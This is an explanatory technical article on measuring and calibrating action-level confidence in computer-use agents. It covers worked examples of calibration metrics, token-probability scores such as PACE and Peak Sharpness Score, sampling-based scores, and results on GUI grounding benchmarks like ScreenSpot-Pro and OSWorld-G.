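# Calibration of action-level confidence in computer-use agents

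## What does it mean for an agent's confidence in a click to be calibrated?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the interface people use. It takes in an image of the screen and responds with clicks, keystrokes, scrolls and menu selections. Most such agents run on a vision-language model, a neural network that accepts images and text and produces text. Any action may be wrong, and Li, Wu and Meng (2026) point out in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* that a second attempt cannot undo a sent payment or a deleted file. Researchers therefore want each action to have a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the action is more likely to be correct. The score is calibrated when it matches the proportion of actions that are correct. If an agent gives a thousand clicks a score of 0.9, about 900 of them should hit the right control.

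Most of the evidence is about single clicks, because a program can check whether a click is correct. Keystrokes and longer sequences need other tests of correctness.

### From screenshot to click

*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a series of steps. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, possibly with a record of earlier steps, and outputs one action. Each action has a kind (click, move or type) and parameters, which for a click are screen coordinates. For example, if the user wants a spreadsheet saved as a PDF, the agent might break the job into smaller instructions, starting with "open the File menu", and respond to the first screenshot with a click at x = 42, y = 18.

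Graphical user interface (GUI) grounding is the part of the step that turns an instruction and a screenshot into the screen position to act on. Many models write the position as text. Others, such as the model in *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), assign probabilities to small patches of the screenshot, and a fixed rule converts those probabilities into a point.

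To test grounding, annotators write an instruction and draw a rectangle, the target box, around the right control. A click counts as correct (y = 1 in the notation of Li, Wu and Meng) if the predicted point lies inside the box, and incorrect (y = 0) otherwise. If a model outputs a rectangle instead of a point, benchmark designers usually treat the centre of that rectangle as the click.

A click counts as correct if it hits the control described in the annotator's instruction, whether or not clicking that control was a sensible next move. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studies single clicks to separate them from planning and from recovery after mistakes. An agent can therefore have well-calibrated confidence of 0.95 on every click and still carry out a bad plan.

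The rule also scores a click one pixel outside the box the same as a click on the far side of the screen, although operating systems often register clicks slightly outside a control's visible edge. To test whether this matters, Kumar and colleagues widened every box by 5 and then 10 pixels. The method that best separated right clicks from wrong ones stayed the same in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, a different method was best at ordering the wrong clicks by how far they missed in 14 of the 16, so a score that detects errors well may be a poor guide to how large they are.

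### Ten clicks, measured five ways

An agent's confidence in its clicks is calibrated when it matches the share of those clicks that are correct. This is separate from ranking quality, which is how reliably correct clicks score higher than wrong ones. A score from 0 to 1,000 could rank clicks perfectly without being meaningful as a probability.

In a hypothetical run of ten clicks, an agent assigns confidence 0.9 to six, and four of those six are correct. It assigns 0.6 to the other four, and one of those is correct. Its accuracy is 0.50 and its mean confidence is 0.78, so it is overconfident overall.

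A reliability diagram shows the confidence levels at which the agent is overconfident. It groups clicks into bins of similar confidence and plots one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct clicks on the vertical. If the scores are calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The ten clicks give two points, (0.9, 0.67) and (0.6, 0.25), both well below the diagonal.

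The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of clicks in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Here the gap is 0.233 for the bin of six clicks and 0.35 for the bin of four, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.28. This equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy only because both bins err in the same direction. If one bin were overconfident and the other underconfident, that difference could be zero even when the ECE was large.

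ECE depends on the choice of bins, since opposite errors can cancel inside a very wide bin. It is also biased upwards on small samples. In a bin of 50 clicks with a true accuracy of 0.5, chance alone typically moves the observed accuracy by about 0.07, so even a perfectly calibrated score will show some error. A published ECE may also describe an adjusted score instead of the raw one. Kumar and colleagues compute ECE after fitting a map from scores to observed accuracy on a separate set of clicks, so their ECE measures how well the score can be corrected.

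The Brier score, which can be computed without bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct click and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, each correct click adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The ten clicks total 2.90, so the Brier score is 0.29. About 0.08 of that comes from miscalibration (the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size). Relabelling the confidence values can't remove the other 0.21, because correct and wrong clicks share the same values.

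The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures ranking quality as the chance that a random correct click has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Five correct and five wrong clicks make 25 pairs. In 12 of them, the correct click has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one has 0.6. Another 11 pairs are ties, worth 5.5, and the last 2 have the order reversed. The AUROC is therefore 17.5 / 25 = 0.70. Kumar and colleagues, among others, score risk instead of confidence and treat wrong clicks as the class to detect. Reversing both the score and the class leaves the AUROC unchanged.

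The accuracy-rejection curve asks what happens when the agent holds back its least confident clicks. It plots the accuracy of the clicks that remain against the fraction held back, and the area under it is the AUARC. Without any rejection the ten clicks have an accuracy of 0.50. Holding back the four at 0.6 raises that to 0.67. Averaged over every possible number of kept clicks, with ties broken at random, the AUARC is 0.62. A perfect ranking of the same ten clicks would reach only 0.82, because half of them are wrong and some wrong ones must eventually come back in. AUARC therefore mixes the quality of the score with the accuracy of the agent, and Li, Wu and Meng print the perfect-ranking ceiling alongside their results for that reason. (Kumar and colleagues use AURC, the same idea with error rate in place of accuracy, where lower is better.)

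If we replace every 0.9 with 0.67 and every 0.6 with 0.25, the clicks and their order stay the same, but each label now matches the accuracy of its group.

| Confidence on the same ten clicks | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on six, 0.6 on four | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.67 on six, 0.25 on four | about 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

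Relabelling the scores removes the calibration error but doesn't improve the ranking, and neither does any other relabelling that preserves their order. In the bottom row, every click gets the agent's average accuracy as its score, which gives an ECE of zero but is useless for picking out errors. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a confidence score is any good. The Brier score does distinguish the two calibrated rows, but a high Brier score doesn't show whether the problem is calibration or ranking.

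### When a ranking is enough

Suppose a person has time to review four of the ten clicks. Reviewing the four with the lowest confidence catches three of the five errors, while reviewing four at random catches two on average. Only the ranking matters here, so the result is the same whether those four have a confidence of 0.6 or 0.25. The same is true for any rule stated as a fraction, such as "run the most confident 60 per cent and hold the rest", and for deciding which clicks should get a second, more expensive attempt by the model.

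The scale of an agent's confidence matters when the agent must weigh the time a review takes against the time needed to undo a mistake. Suppose a wrong click takes 20 seconds to undo, and a review takes 5 seconds and always catches the error. The agent should act without review only if (1 − p) × 20 is below 5, which means the probability p of a correct click must exceed 0.75. The six clicks originally labeled 0.9 pass this test, but two of them are wrong, so undoing the errors takes 40 seconds, while reviewing all six would have taken 30. With the corrected label of 0.67, the agent sends them to review. The correction doesn't change how the clicks are ranked, so the bad decision came entirely from the scale.

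Estimating the chance that a sequence of actions will succeed also requires calibrated probabilities. If errors were independent, ten clicks that each had a 0.9 chance of success would all succeed about 35 per cent of the time. With a 0.67 chance each, they would all succeed about 2 per cent of the time. A calibration error that looks tolerable on one click therefore becomes very large over a task.

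Kumar and colleagues broadly recommend using AUROC or a rejection measure to choose a confidence score if the aim is to hold back bad clicks, and checking ECE and the Brier score if someone will read the score as a risk. Many papers on click confidence report only results of the first kind. Li, Wu and Meng say they evaluate their score as a ranking signal, not as a calibrated probability.

### The benchmarks behind the numbers

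Calibration is always calibration on some collection of clicks, so it matters which collection. Four benchmarks recur in this research.

ScreenSpot-v2 represents everyday software, with 1,272 instructions on phone, desktop and web screens. According to *GUI-Actor* (2025), it fixes annotation errors and ambiguous instructions in an earlier benchmark, ScreenSpot, and keeps the same number of samples. *V2P* (2025) finds that large targets, with an area of at least nine patches of 14 by 14 pixels, dominate the set, so even an imprecise model's click often lands inside the target's box.

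Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) built *ScreenSpot-Pro* as a harder benchmark. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 professional applications such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, plus the Windows, macOS and Linux desktops. People with at least five years' experience of the software recorded the tasks, and at least two annotators reviewed each one. The average target fills 0.07 per cent of the screenshot, compared with 2.01 per cent in the original ScreenSpot, which used screenshots cropped to part of the screen. On a 1920 × 1080 display, those shares equal squares about 38 and 204 pixels wide.

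Xie and colleagues object that ScreenSpot-Pro gets its difficulty from extreme resolutions that few people use. Their benchmark, OSWorld-G, uses only 720p and 1080p screens, sampled from earlier agents' runs in OSWorld, a test environment for desktop tasks. It has 564 samples covering 32 types of interface element, and some targets are as narrow as the gap between two characters of text. In 54 samples the instruction is impossible, such as clicking a Firefox icon that is not on the screen. Any click in these samples is wrong, so a calibrated confidence in it would be near zero. Xie and colleagues found that models almost never refuse such instructions, even after training on examples of refusal.

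*UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of programs, with 83 open-source desktop applications. Of its click instructions, 1,772 name a control, 1,772 describe what the control does, and 1,935 give its position relative to a neighbour ("What is directly above the 'Exit' button?"). The screenshots are crowded, with an average of 71 labelled elements each.

The table also includes average screenshot sizes from *FocusUI* (2026) and the accuracy Kumar and colleagues measured for four open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

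| Benchmark | Click instructions | Software | Average screenshot (pixels) | Targets | Accuracy, four open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 1,272 | Everyday phone, desktop and web | 1725 × 1657 | Mostly large; 2.01% of the image in the original ScreenSpot | 0.88–0.96 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | 23 professional applications, 3 operating systems | 3267 × 1727 | 0.07% of the image on average | 0.27–0.58 |
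| OSWorld-G | 564, of which 54 impossible | Desktop software from OSWorld runs | 1696 × 955 | From panels and icons to gaps between characters | 0.34–0.66 |
| UI-Vision | 5,479 | 83 open-source desktop applications | 1851 × 1034 | One of about 71 labelled elements per screenshot | 0.15–0.53 |

Published task counts vary a little. *GUI-Libra* (2026) lists 1,269 tasks for ScreenSpot-v2 and 1,555 for ScreenSpot-Pro, and FocusUI's count of 5,790 for UI-Vision includes 311 queries for a whole region of the screen. Accuracies also depend on the set-up. When Kumar and colleagues allowed one attempt with no tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.367 on ScreenSpot-Pro. They cite 0.854 for the same model when it can crop and zoom repeatedly.

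Target size explains part of the spread. Li and colleagues found that four models all lost accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 as the target box shrank. On a different set of tasks, *PointerBench* (2026) reports accuracy 10.7 percentage points higher on the largest quarter of targets than on the smallest, though size does not fully account for the errors. Size also makes confidence harder to calibrate, because the probability that a click is correct depends on the target box, which the model is not given. If a model's click could fall anywhere within a 40-pixel patch, it would almost surely be correct on a button 200 pixels wide but would probably miss a 15-pixel icon, even though the model's uncertainty about position is the same in both cases.

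Differences in accuracy also make a low ECE easier to get on some benchmarks than on others. If every click by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the four open-weight models, were given a confidence of 0.9, its ECE on ScreenSpot-v2 would look excellent at 0.02, because its accuracy there is 0.883. On UI-Vision, where its accuracy is 0.152, the ECE would be 0.75. The AUROC would be 0.5 on both. A good ECE on ScreenSpot-v2 may therefore show little more than that the agent is usually right there and its score is usually high. High accuracy also makes AUROC harder to measure. The best of the four models has an accuracy of 0.955 on ScreenSpot-v2, so any AUROC computed there depends on only about 57 wrong clicks.

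## How is a confidence in a click computed from token probabilities?

Most of the agents in this research write a click as text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, here usually a single digit. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the one it writes. Computing a confidence score from the probabilities of the click's digits therefore takes almost no extra computation.

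### Six digits, six distributions

Many agents use a fixed grid that runs from 0 to 999 on each axis, whatever the screen's resolution. To click at x = 417, y = 263, the agent writes the coordinate tokens 4, 1, 7, 2, 6 and 3, together with brackets, commas and perhaps the name of the action. Before each token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. In greedy decoding, the agent writes the most probable token and repeats the process for the next one.

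Each distribution depends on the digits before it, so the probability of the 1 in 417 is the probability of a 1 given that x starts with 4. If the 4 is wrong, the model can still put high probability on the digits that follow, because they only specify a position within the wrong part of the screen.

The digits also differ in how far they move the click. An error of one moves it by 100 grid units in the hundreds digit, 10 in the tens digit, and 1 in the units digit. On this grid, an average-sized ScreenSpot-Pro target is a square about 26 units wide. If a click is aimed at the centre of that square, any error in a hundreds digit puts it outside the target. An error in a tens digit does so only if the digit is off by two or more, and an error in a units digit never does.

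### Turning the digits into one score

Suppose that on each axis the chosen digits have probabilities 0.95, 0.8 and 0.2. The simplest scores combine these six numbers.

| Score | Calculation | Value for this click |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Product of all six | 0.023 |
| Lowest token probability | Smallest of the six | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean | Sixth root of the product | 0.53 |
| Mean token probability | Sum divided by six | 0.65 |

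Sequence probability is the model's probability of writing exactly these digits. It shrinks as the text gets longer, which is one reason to prefer a mean. Perplexity, another common score, is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is 1.87 here, and a lower value means more confidence.

All of these scores ignore how the model divides the remaining probability among the digits it didn't write. The top-two gap takes some account of it by subtracting the second-highest logit from the highest. Entropy uses the whole distribution at a position:

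H = −sum over tokens of p × ln p

The entropy H is 0 if one token has all the probability and 2.30 if ten digits share it equally. Coordinate entropy is the average of H over the coordinate tokens, with the sign reversed when a higher score should mean more confidence.

The top-two gap and entropy can rank the certainty of two digits differently. If a digit has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2 is all on one rival digit, the gap is 1.39 and the entropy is 0.50. If the 0.2 is instead spread evenly over the other nine digits, the gap rises to 3.58, which suggests more confidence, but the entropy also rises, to 0.94, which suggests less.

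### Why none of these is the chance of a correct click

Suppose the target box is the ten-by-ten cell around the click, so that any position with the same hundreds and tens digits is correct. If the axes are independent, the model's probability of clicking inside the box is (0.95 × 0.8)² = 0.58. The sequence probability of 0.023 is far too low because it counts only one of the hundred correct positions. The mean of 0.65 is close to 0.58 only by coincidence, because it doesn't depend on the size of the target. The probability of clicking inside the target would be 0.95² = 0.90 if the target filled the whole 100-by-100 cell, and 0.023 if it were a single grid point.

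The 0.58 is the model's probability of writing a position inside the target box, and the agent couldn't compute it without knowing where the box is. It equals the chance that the click is correct only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A model that confuses Save with Save As can put nearly all its probability on a position in the middle of the wrong button.

The text around the digits can also inflate the mean token probability. In the example, adding 14 tokens of punctuation and formatting, each with a probability close to 1, raises the mean from 0.65 to about 0.90 without changing the click. In *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, Li and colleagues find that this average stays high on ScreenSpot-Pro even for agents that get more than half of the clicks wrong.

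These scores may still rank clicks well, though not reliably. Kumar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.873 for sequence probability with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, close to the 0.883 of the best of their 27 methods. With the 72-billion-parameter version of the model on ScreenSpot-v2, the AUROC was 0.664.

### Peak Sharpness Score

None of the scores so far uses the fact that digits have an order. If the best digit is 6, then 5 and 7 stand for nearby positions and should have higher logits than 1 or 9. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this pattern often doesn't hold when an agent clicks the wrong icon or an empty part of the screen. The paper proposes the Peak Sharpness Score to detect such cases.

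The score uses the digits that mostly determine the position, such as the 7 in x = 0.71. For each one it takes the ten logits v₀ to v₉ and finds the highest, m. It then computes the average slope from v₀ up to the peak and from the peak down to v₉, weights each slope by its length, and multiplies the result by m and a constant of 4.5. In an average slope, however, all the intermediate steps cancel. For any peak between 1 and 8, the formula reduces to:

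Peak Sharpness Score = m × (m − (v₀ + v₉) / 2)

The score uses only three of the ten digit logits, so it doesn't change if the peak is at 6 and the model gives the distant digit 2 a logit almost as high, even though such breaks in continuity motivated the score.

Tao and colleagues tested the score on the original ScreenSpot and sorted the wrong clicks into near misses and other errors. For ShowUI-2B, a small agent model, correct clicks averaged 0.59, near misses 0.54 and other errors 0.40. For UGround-V1-2B, the averages were 0.52, 0.43 and 0.25. The standard deviations were around 0.3, so the groups overlap heavily. If the scores followed a bell curve, the AUROCs for separating correct clicks from other errors would be about 0.66 for ShowUI-2B and 0.76 for UGround-V1-2B. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, the averages were 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, so using the score to separate correct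 clicks from wrong ones would be close to guessing.

The difference between correct clicks and near misses was not statistically significant. Perplexity showed a similar gradient, rising from 1.12 for correct clicks to 1.17 for near misses, 1.30 for clicks near a wrong icon and 1.33 for clicks near no icon. This makes sense if near misses happen when the agent finds the right control but clicks slightly outside it. In that case, a token score can detect the choice of a wrong control much more easily than a click a few pixels outside the right one.

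### Weighting each digit by its place

Li and colleagues start from the fact that some digits of a coordinate move the click farther than others. If the model spreads its probability over all ten units digits, the possible clicks are one grid unit apart and may all hit the same button. The same spread over the hundreds digits covers the whole width of the screen, yet coordinate entropy treats the two cases as equally uncertain.

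Their alternative, Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE), follows from a simple model of error. Suppose a wrong digit is off by one. The click then moves by the digit's place value v, which is 100, 10 or 1. If the chance of such an error grows in proportion to the digit's entropy H, the expected displacement from that digit is proportional to v × H. Adding up the digits on both axes, dividing by the total weight and reversing the sign gives the score:

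PACE = −(sum of v^α × H) / (sum of v^α)

When the exponent α is 1, the hundreds digits have about 90 per cent of the weight, the tens digits 9 per cent and the units digits 1 per cent. When α is 0, all digits have equal weight and PACE is the same as coordinate entropy.

Two clicks by EvoCUA-8B, an open-weight agent model, in the statistics program Stata show the difference. (The tens entropies below follow from the two published averages for each click.)

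| Click in Stata | H, hundreds | H, tens | H, units | Equal weights | Place weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.19 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

For the correct click, the place-weighted average is (100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 2.29) / 111 = 0.35. Almost all the uncertainty is about the exact spot within a small area. For the wrong click, the model divided its probability among five options for the hundreds digit, wrote one of them, and then gave the remaining digits high probability. The correct click is therefore the more uncertain of the two under equal weights, but the less uncertain under place weights. When Li and colleagues showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was correct, it gave "correct" a probability of 0.98 for both clicks.

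The PACE paper describes its error model as a heuristic, because entropy is not a distance. An even split between the digits 4 and 5 has the same entropy as an even split between 1 and 9, so PACE discards the ordering that Tao and colleagues wanted to use. PACE also overstates uncertainty at the boundary between two hundreds. An even split between x = 499 and x = 500 is an uncertainty of one grid unit, but because the hundreds digit differs, the weighted entropy on that axis is 0.62. An even split between 504 and 505 gives 0.006.

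### How well PACE ranks clicks

Li and colleagues compared PACE with twelve other scores on three agents, EvoCUA-8B, MAI-UI-8B and UGround-V1-7B. All the scores rate the agent's greedy click. Some use every token in the response, and others use only the coordinate tokens. Three rely on stated confidence or another form of self-assessment. Two more come from *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026), which measures how widely ten sampled clicks scatter over the screen. The table gives each score's AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro and its compute relative to producing the click once.

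| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 | 1× |
| Stated confidence after self-critique | 0.547 | 0.513 | 0.404 | 2× |
| Probability of answering "correct" | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 2× |
| Mean token probability, all tokens | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 | 1× |
| Entropy, all tokens | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 1× |
| SafeGround, entropy of samples | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 | 10× |
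| SafeGround, combined | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 | 10× |
| Highest entropy of any coordinate token | 0.780 | 0.652 | 0.812 | 1× |
| Top-two gap, coordinate tokens | 0.826 | 0.718 | 0.824 | 1× |
| Mean token probability, coordinate tokens | 0.837 | 0.728 | 0.850 | 1× |
| Coordinate entropy | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 | 1× |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 | 1× |

The thirteenth score, the lowest token value in the whole response, reached 0.726, 0.643 and 0.761. Li and colleagues label their top-two gap "PSS", after Tao and colleagues, but their formula differs from the one in that paper, so the table has no results for the Peak Sharpness Score itself.

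PACE ranks first for all three agents. Asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 does worse than guessing for all three, so wrong clicks tended to get higher ratings than correct ones. Most of the improvement over the older scores comes from restricting the calculation to coordinate tokens. For EvoCUA-8B, that alone raises the mean token probability from 0.764 to 0.837. The exception is MAI-UI-8B, where entropy over all tokens slightly beats coordinate entropy and PACE leads only because of the place weights.

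Those weights improve only slightly on coordinate entropy, by 0.010, 0.031 and 0.025 for the three agents. Li and colleagues resampled the clicks 2,000 times to compute 95 per cent intervals, and only the interval for EvoCUA-8B (−0.007 to 0.026) includes zero. Across eight agents, the mean gain is 0.019 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.066 on ScreenSpot-v2. Target size may explain the difference. The average target in the original ScreenSpot is about 142 grid units wide, so a click often lands inside it even when the tens digit is badly wrong, and the hundreds digit usually determines whether the click hits. Despite the larger gain, the rankings on ScreenSpot-v2 are weaker overall, with PACE between 0.596 and 0.837.

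Tests on single digits support giving more weight to higher places. Averaged over agents, the entropy of the units digit alone has an AUROC of 0.65, the tens digit 0.77 and the hundreds digit 0.82. The exact weights hardly matter. Using only the hundreds digits gives a mean AUROC of 0.847 for the three main agents, against 0.851 for PACE, and weights fitted to the data (0.71, 0.28 and 0.01) also give 0.851. Any exponent from 0.3 to 2 stays within 0.01 of the best result. It does matter which digit gets the largest weight, since shuffling the weights among the places lowers AUROC by more than four points.

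The lower digits are still useful when the hundreds digits are right. In 619 clicks by EvoCUA-8B that fell in the same 100-by-100 cell as the centre of the target, the tens digit had an AUROC of 0.812 and the hundreds digit 0.746. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they sorted errors by distance. For clicks that were off by at least 150 pixels, PACE beat coordinate entropy on all three agents (0.920 against 0.858 for EvoCUA-8B). For misses of under 50 pixels, coordinate entropy was better on two of the three (0.832 against 0.789 for EvoCUA-8B). Like the Peak Sharpness Score, PACE is worse at detecting near misses than large errors.

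Confidence scores with a good AUROC can also be unreliable among the most confident clicks, which selective execution relies on. For UI-TARS-7B-DPO, another open-weight agent, the top 20 per cent of clicks by PACE were 63.5 per cent correct, but the top 5 per cent were only 40.5 per cent correct. Raising the threshold from the top 20 to the top 5 per cent would therefore have made this agent less accurate. For EvoCUA-8B, the same change raised accuracy from 93.2 to 97.7 per cent. PACE was also little help in choosing between agents. Li and colleagues took the most confident click from a pool of six agents on each of 512 tasks. These clicks were correct 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for always using the best agent, a difference within statistical noise.

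### Which clicks are in the comparison

The main results include only clicks where the agent wrote each coordinate as exactly three separate digits. If an agent writes 42 instead of 042, this rule excludes every click in the left or top tenth of the screen, where many menus and toolbars are.

It also seems to leave an easier set. A perfect ranking of EvoCUA-8B's clicks would have an AUARC of 0.879, which implies an accuracy of about 0.55 on that set. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues report that the agent's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro is 0.352.

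The stated-confidence scores don't seem to be computed on that set of clicks. A random ranking has an AUARC equal to the accuracy. Stated confidence after self-critique has an AUROC just above chance, so its AUARC for EvoCUA-8B should be near 0.55, but it is 0.407. For MAI-UI-8B, the same score has an AUARC of 0.495, which is close to the agent's overall accuracy of 0.494 rather than the roughly 0.61 implied by the ceiling. Most likely, the stated-confidence rows include all clicks, while the coordinate rows include only those in the three-digit format.

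The rows for sampling and for all tokens show weaker signs of the same mismatch. For MAI-UI-8B, entropy over all tokens has a higher AUROC than coordinate entropy but a lower AUARC (0.738 against 0.763), although the two rankings could also differ in shape in a way that causes this. The comparison between PACE and coordinate entropy is reliable because Li and colleagues paired those scores click by click, but the margins over the other families are less certain.

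### Where place weighting applies

PACE requires each digit to be a separate token and each digit position to have a fixed meaning on the screen. CogAgent-9B fails the first condition because it merges several digits into one token, so the hundreds digit has no distribution of its own. Qwen2.5-VL-32B fails the second because its pixel coordinates depend on the size of the image, and place weights lowered its AUROC by 0.012 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.025 on ScreenSpot-v2. Li and colleagues recommend plain coordinate entropy in both cases.

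Even when the screen size is fixed, a weighted score can work better without the fourth digit. On 4,916 clicks from AndroidControl, a set of phone tasks with a 924 × 2100 screen, the thousands digit hardly varies because it is rarely above one. Giving it a weight of 1,000 improved on coordinate entropy by 0.020. Dropping it and weighting the other three digits as usual raised the improvement to 0.061.

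PACE is also only a ranking score. Its values are zero or negative, and a value such as −0.35 doesn't correspond to a particular chance of success unless the score is recalibrated on labelled examples.

### Do sampled clicks work better?

By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the spread of sampled clicks predicted errors on ScreenSpot-Pro better than token probability did.

One method runs the model ten times at a temperature of 1.0, so that it draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. The method divides the screen into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, counts the clicks in each patch, discards patches with no more than 30 per cent of the highest count, and joins neighbouring patches into regions. Each region's score is the average share of clicks per patch. The method then combines three measures of spread into one score: how close the top two regions' scores are (weighted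 0.2), the entropy across regions (0.2), and one minus the sum of squared shares (0.6). It also sets a threshold to cap the share of wrong clicks.

If seven of ten clicks fall in one patch and the other three in a distant patch, the three measures are 0.43, 0.88 and 0.42, and the combined uncertainty is 0.51. If all ten fall in one patch, the combined uncertainty is close to zero. Unlike the token scores, this procedure treats clicks on neighbouring patches as agreement even when their coordinates have different digits, so it avoids PACE's problem with 499 and 500.

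The baseline in SafeGround is one minus the average token probability. SafeGround compares its method with this baseline on four of the six models, because the other two, both versions of GUI-Actor, don't write coordinates as tokens.

| Model, ScreenSpot-Pro | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, SafeGround combined |
|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-3B | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| Holo1.5-7B | 0.698 | 0.753 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.784 | 0.802 |
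| GTA1-7B | 0.611 | 0.634 |

The combined score's advantage over the token baseline is between 0.02 and 0.05 and depends on the temperature. For Holo1.5-3B, the combined score falls to 0.758 at a temperature of 0.7, level with the token baseline, and to 0.682 at 0.3.

Wang and colleagues average over the output tokens and don't test a score restricted to coordinates, so they never compare sampling with the strongest kind of token score. That can't fully explain why their results differ from those of Li and colleagues, who also tested the mean probability over all tokens and found that it beat both SafeGround scores on all three of their agents.

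The papers also differ in which click they judge. Li and colleagues judge the greedy click, while Wang and colleagues write that they pick one of the ten samples at random, although their pseudocode lists a separate main prediction. Judging a random sample could favour sampling. In the example with seven clicks on one control and three on another, if the seven are correct, the greedy click would probably be correct too, and the spread would wrongly cast doubt on it. A click picked at random would be wrong three times in ten, and the spread directly measures that risk.

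A third set of results suggests that the model is the main cause. Kumar and colleagues tested both kinds of score on four models, always judging the greedy click. They used five samples per click and simpler measures of agreement than SafeGround's. The table shows the best score of each kind on ScreenSpot-Pro, and how often the token scores did better across the four benchmarks.

| Model | Best token score | Best sampling score | Benchmarks where tokens won |
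|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.873 | 0.817 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.804 | 0.505 | 2 of 4 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.780 | 0.637 | 4 of 4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.780 | 0.814 | 0 of 4 |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the only model in this table that Wang and colleagues also tested, and the two papers nearly agree on it. Token scores reach 0.780 and sampling reaches 0.814 in this table, compared with 0.784 and 0.802 in SafeGround. Sampling scores higher for this model even when the click is greedy. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B, token scores do better on every benchmark. The main comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues share no models, so both may be right about the models they chose. The choice of click could still affect the size of the gap between sampling and token scores, and nobody has yet compared the two choices on the same model with the same scores.

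Wang and colleagues note that the spread of a model's samples carries little information if the samples hardly vary, a weakness that would differ between models. It doesn't obviously explain the 0.505 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, since sampling reached 0.776 with the same model on OSWorld-G.

These results favour testing both kinds of score on the agent in question. The two can also be combined, as in one method from Kumar and colleagues' benchmark, which multiplies the log-probability of the greedy click by the share of samples that land near it. It reached 0.837 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, better than either kind alone, and 0.865 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, slightly below sequence probability. None of the token scores in that benchmark weights digits by place, as PACE does, so PACE still lacks an independent test.

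Both the combination and PACE require token probabilities, which API-only models often don't provide. Kumar and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so sampling is the only one of the two approaches available for those models.

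## Do token probabilities match accuracy, on everyday software and on specialist software?

On everyday software, token probabilities can match accuracy quite well on average, but on specialist software they are much too high. The clearest comparison is in the PACE paper, where Li, Wu and Meng average the probabilities of all the tokens an agent writes and compare that average with the agent's accuracy.

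| Agent and benchmark | Mean token probability | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.952 | 0.945 | +0.007 |
| MAI-UI-8B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.939 | 0.494 | +0.445 |
| EvoCUA-8B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.875 | 0.910 | −0.035 |
| EvoCUA-8B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.833 | 0.352 | +0.481 |

Between the two benchmarks, MAI-UI-8B's accuracy falls by 45 percentage points, but its average confidence falls by only about one point. The close match between confidence and accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 is therefore weak evidence of calibration, since a constant score of 0.94 would match just as well.

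The ECE can't be smaller than these differences, so MAI-UI-8B's would be at least 0.445 on ScreenSpot-Pro. On ScreenSpot-v2 it would be at least 0.007 and could be much higher.

### Checking the accuracy of EvoCUA-8B

The accuracy of 0.352 is well below the 0.55 implied by the perfect-ranking ceiling, and other results in the PACE paper confirm that the two figures describe different sets of clicks. Li, Wu and Meng report that 81.0 per cent of EvoCUA-8B's clicks are correct in the half that PACE ranks as most confident. Even if every click in the other half were wrong, overall accuracy would be 0.405, which is still above 0.352.

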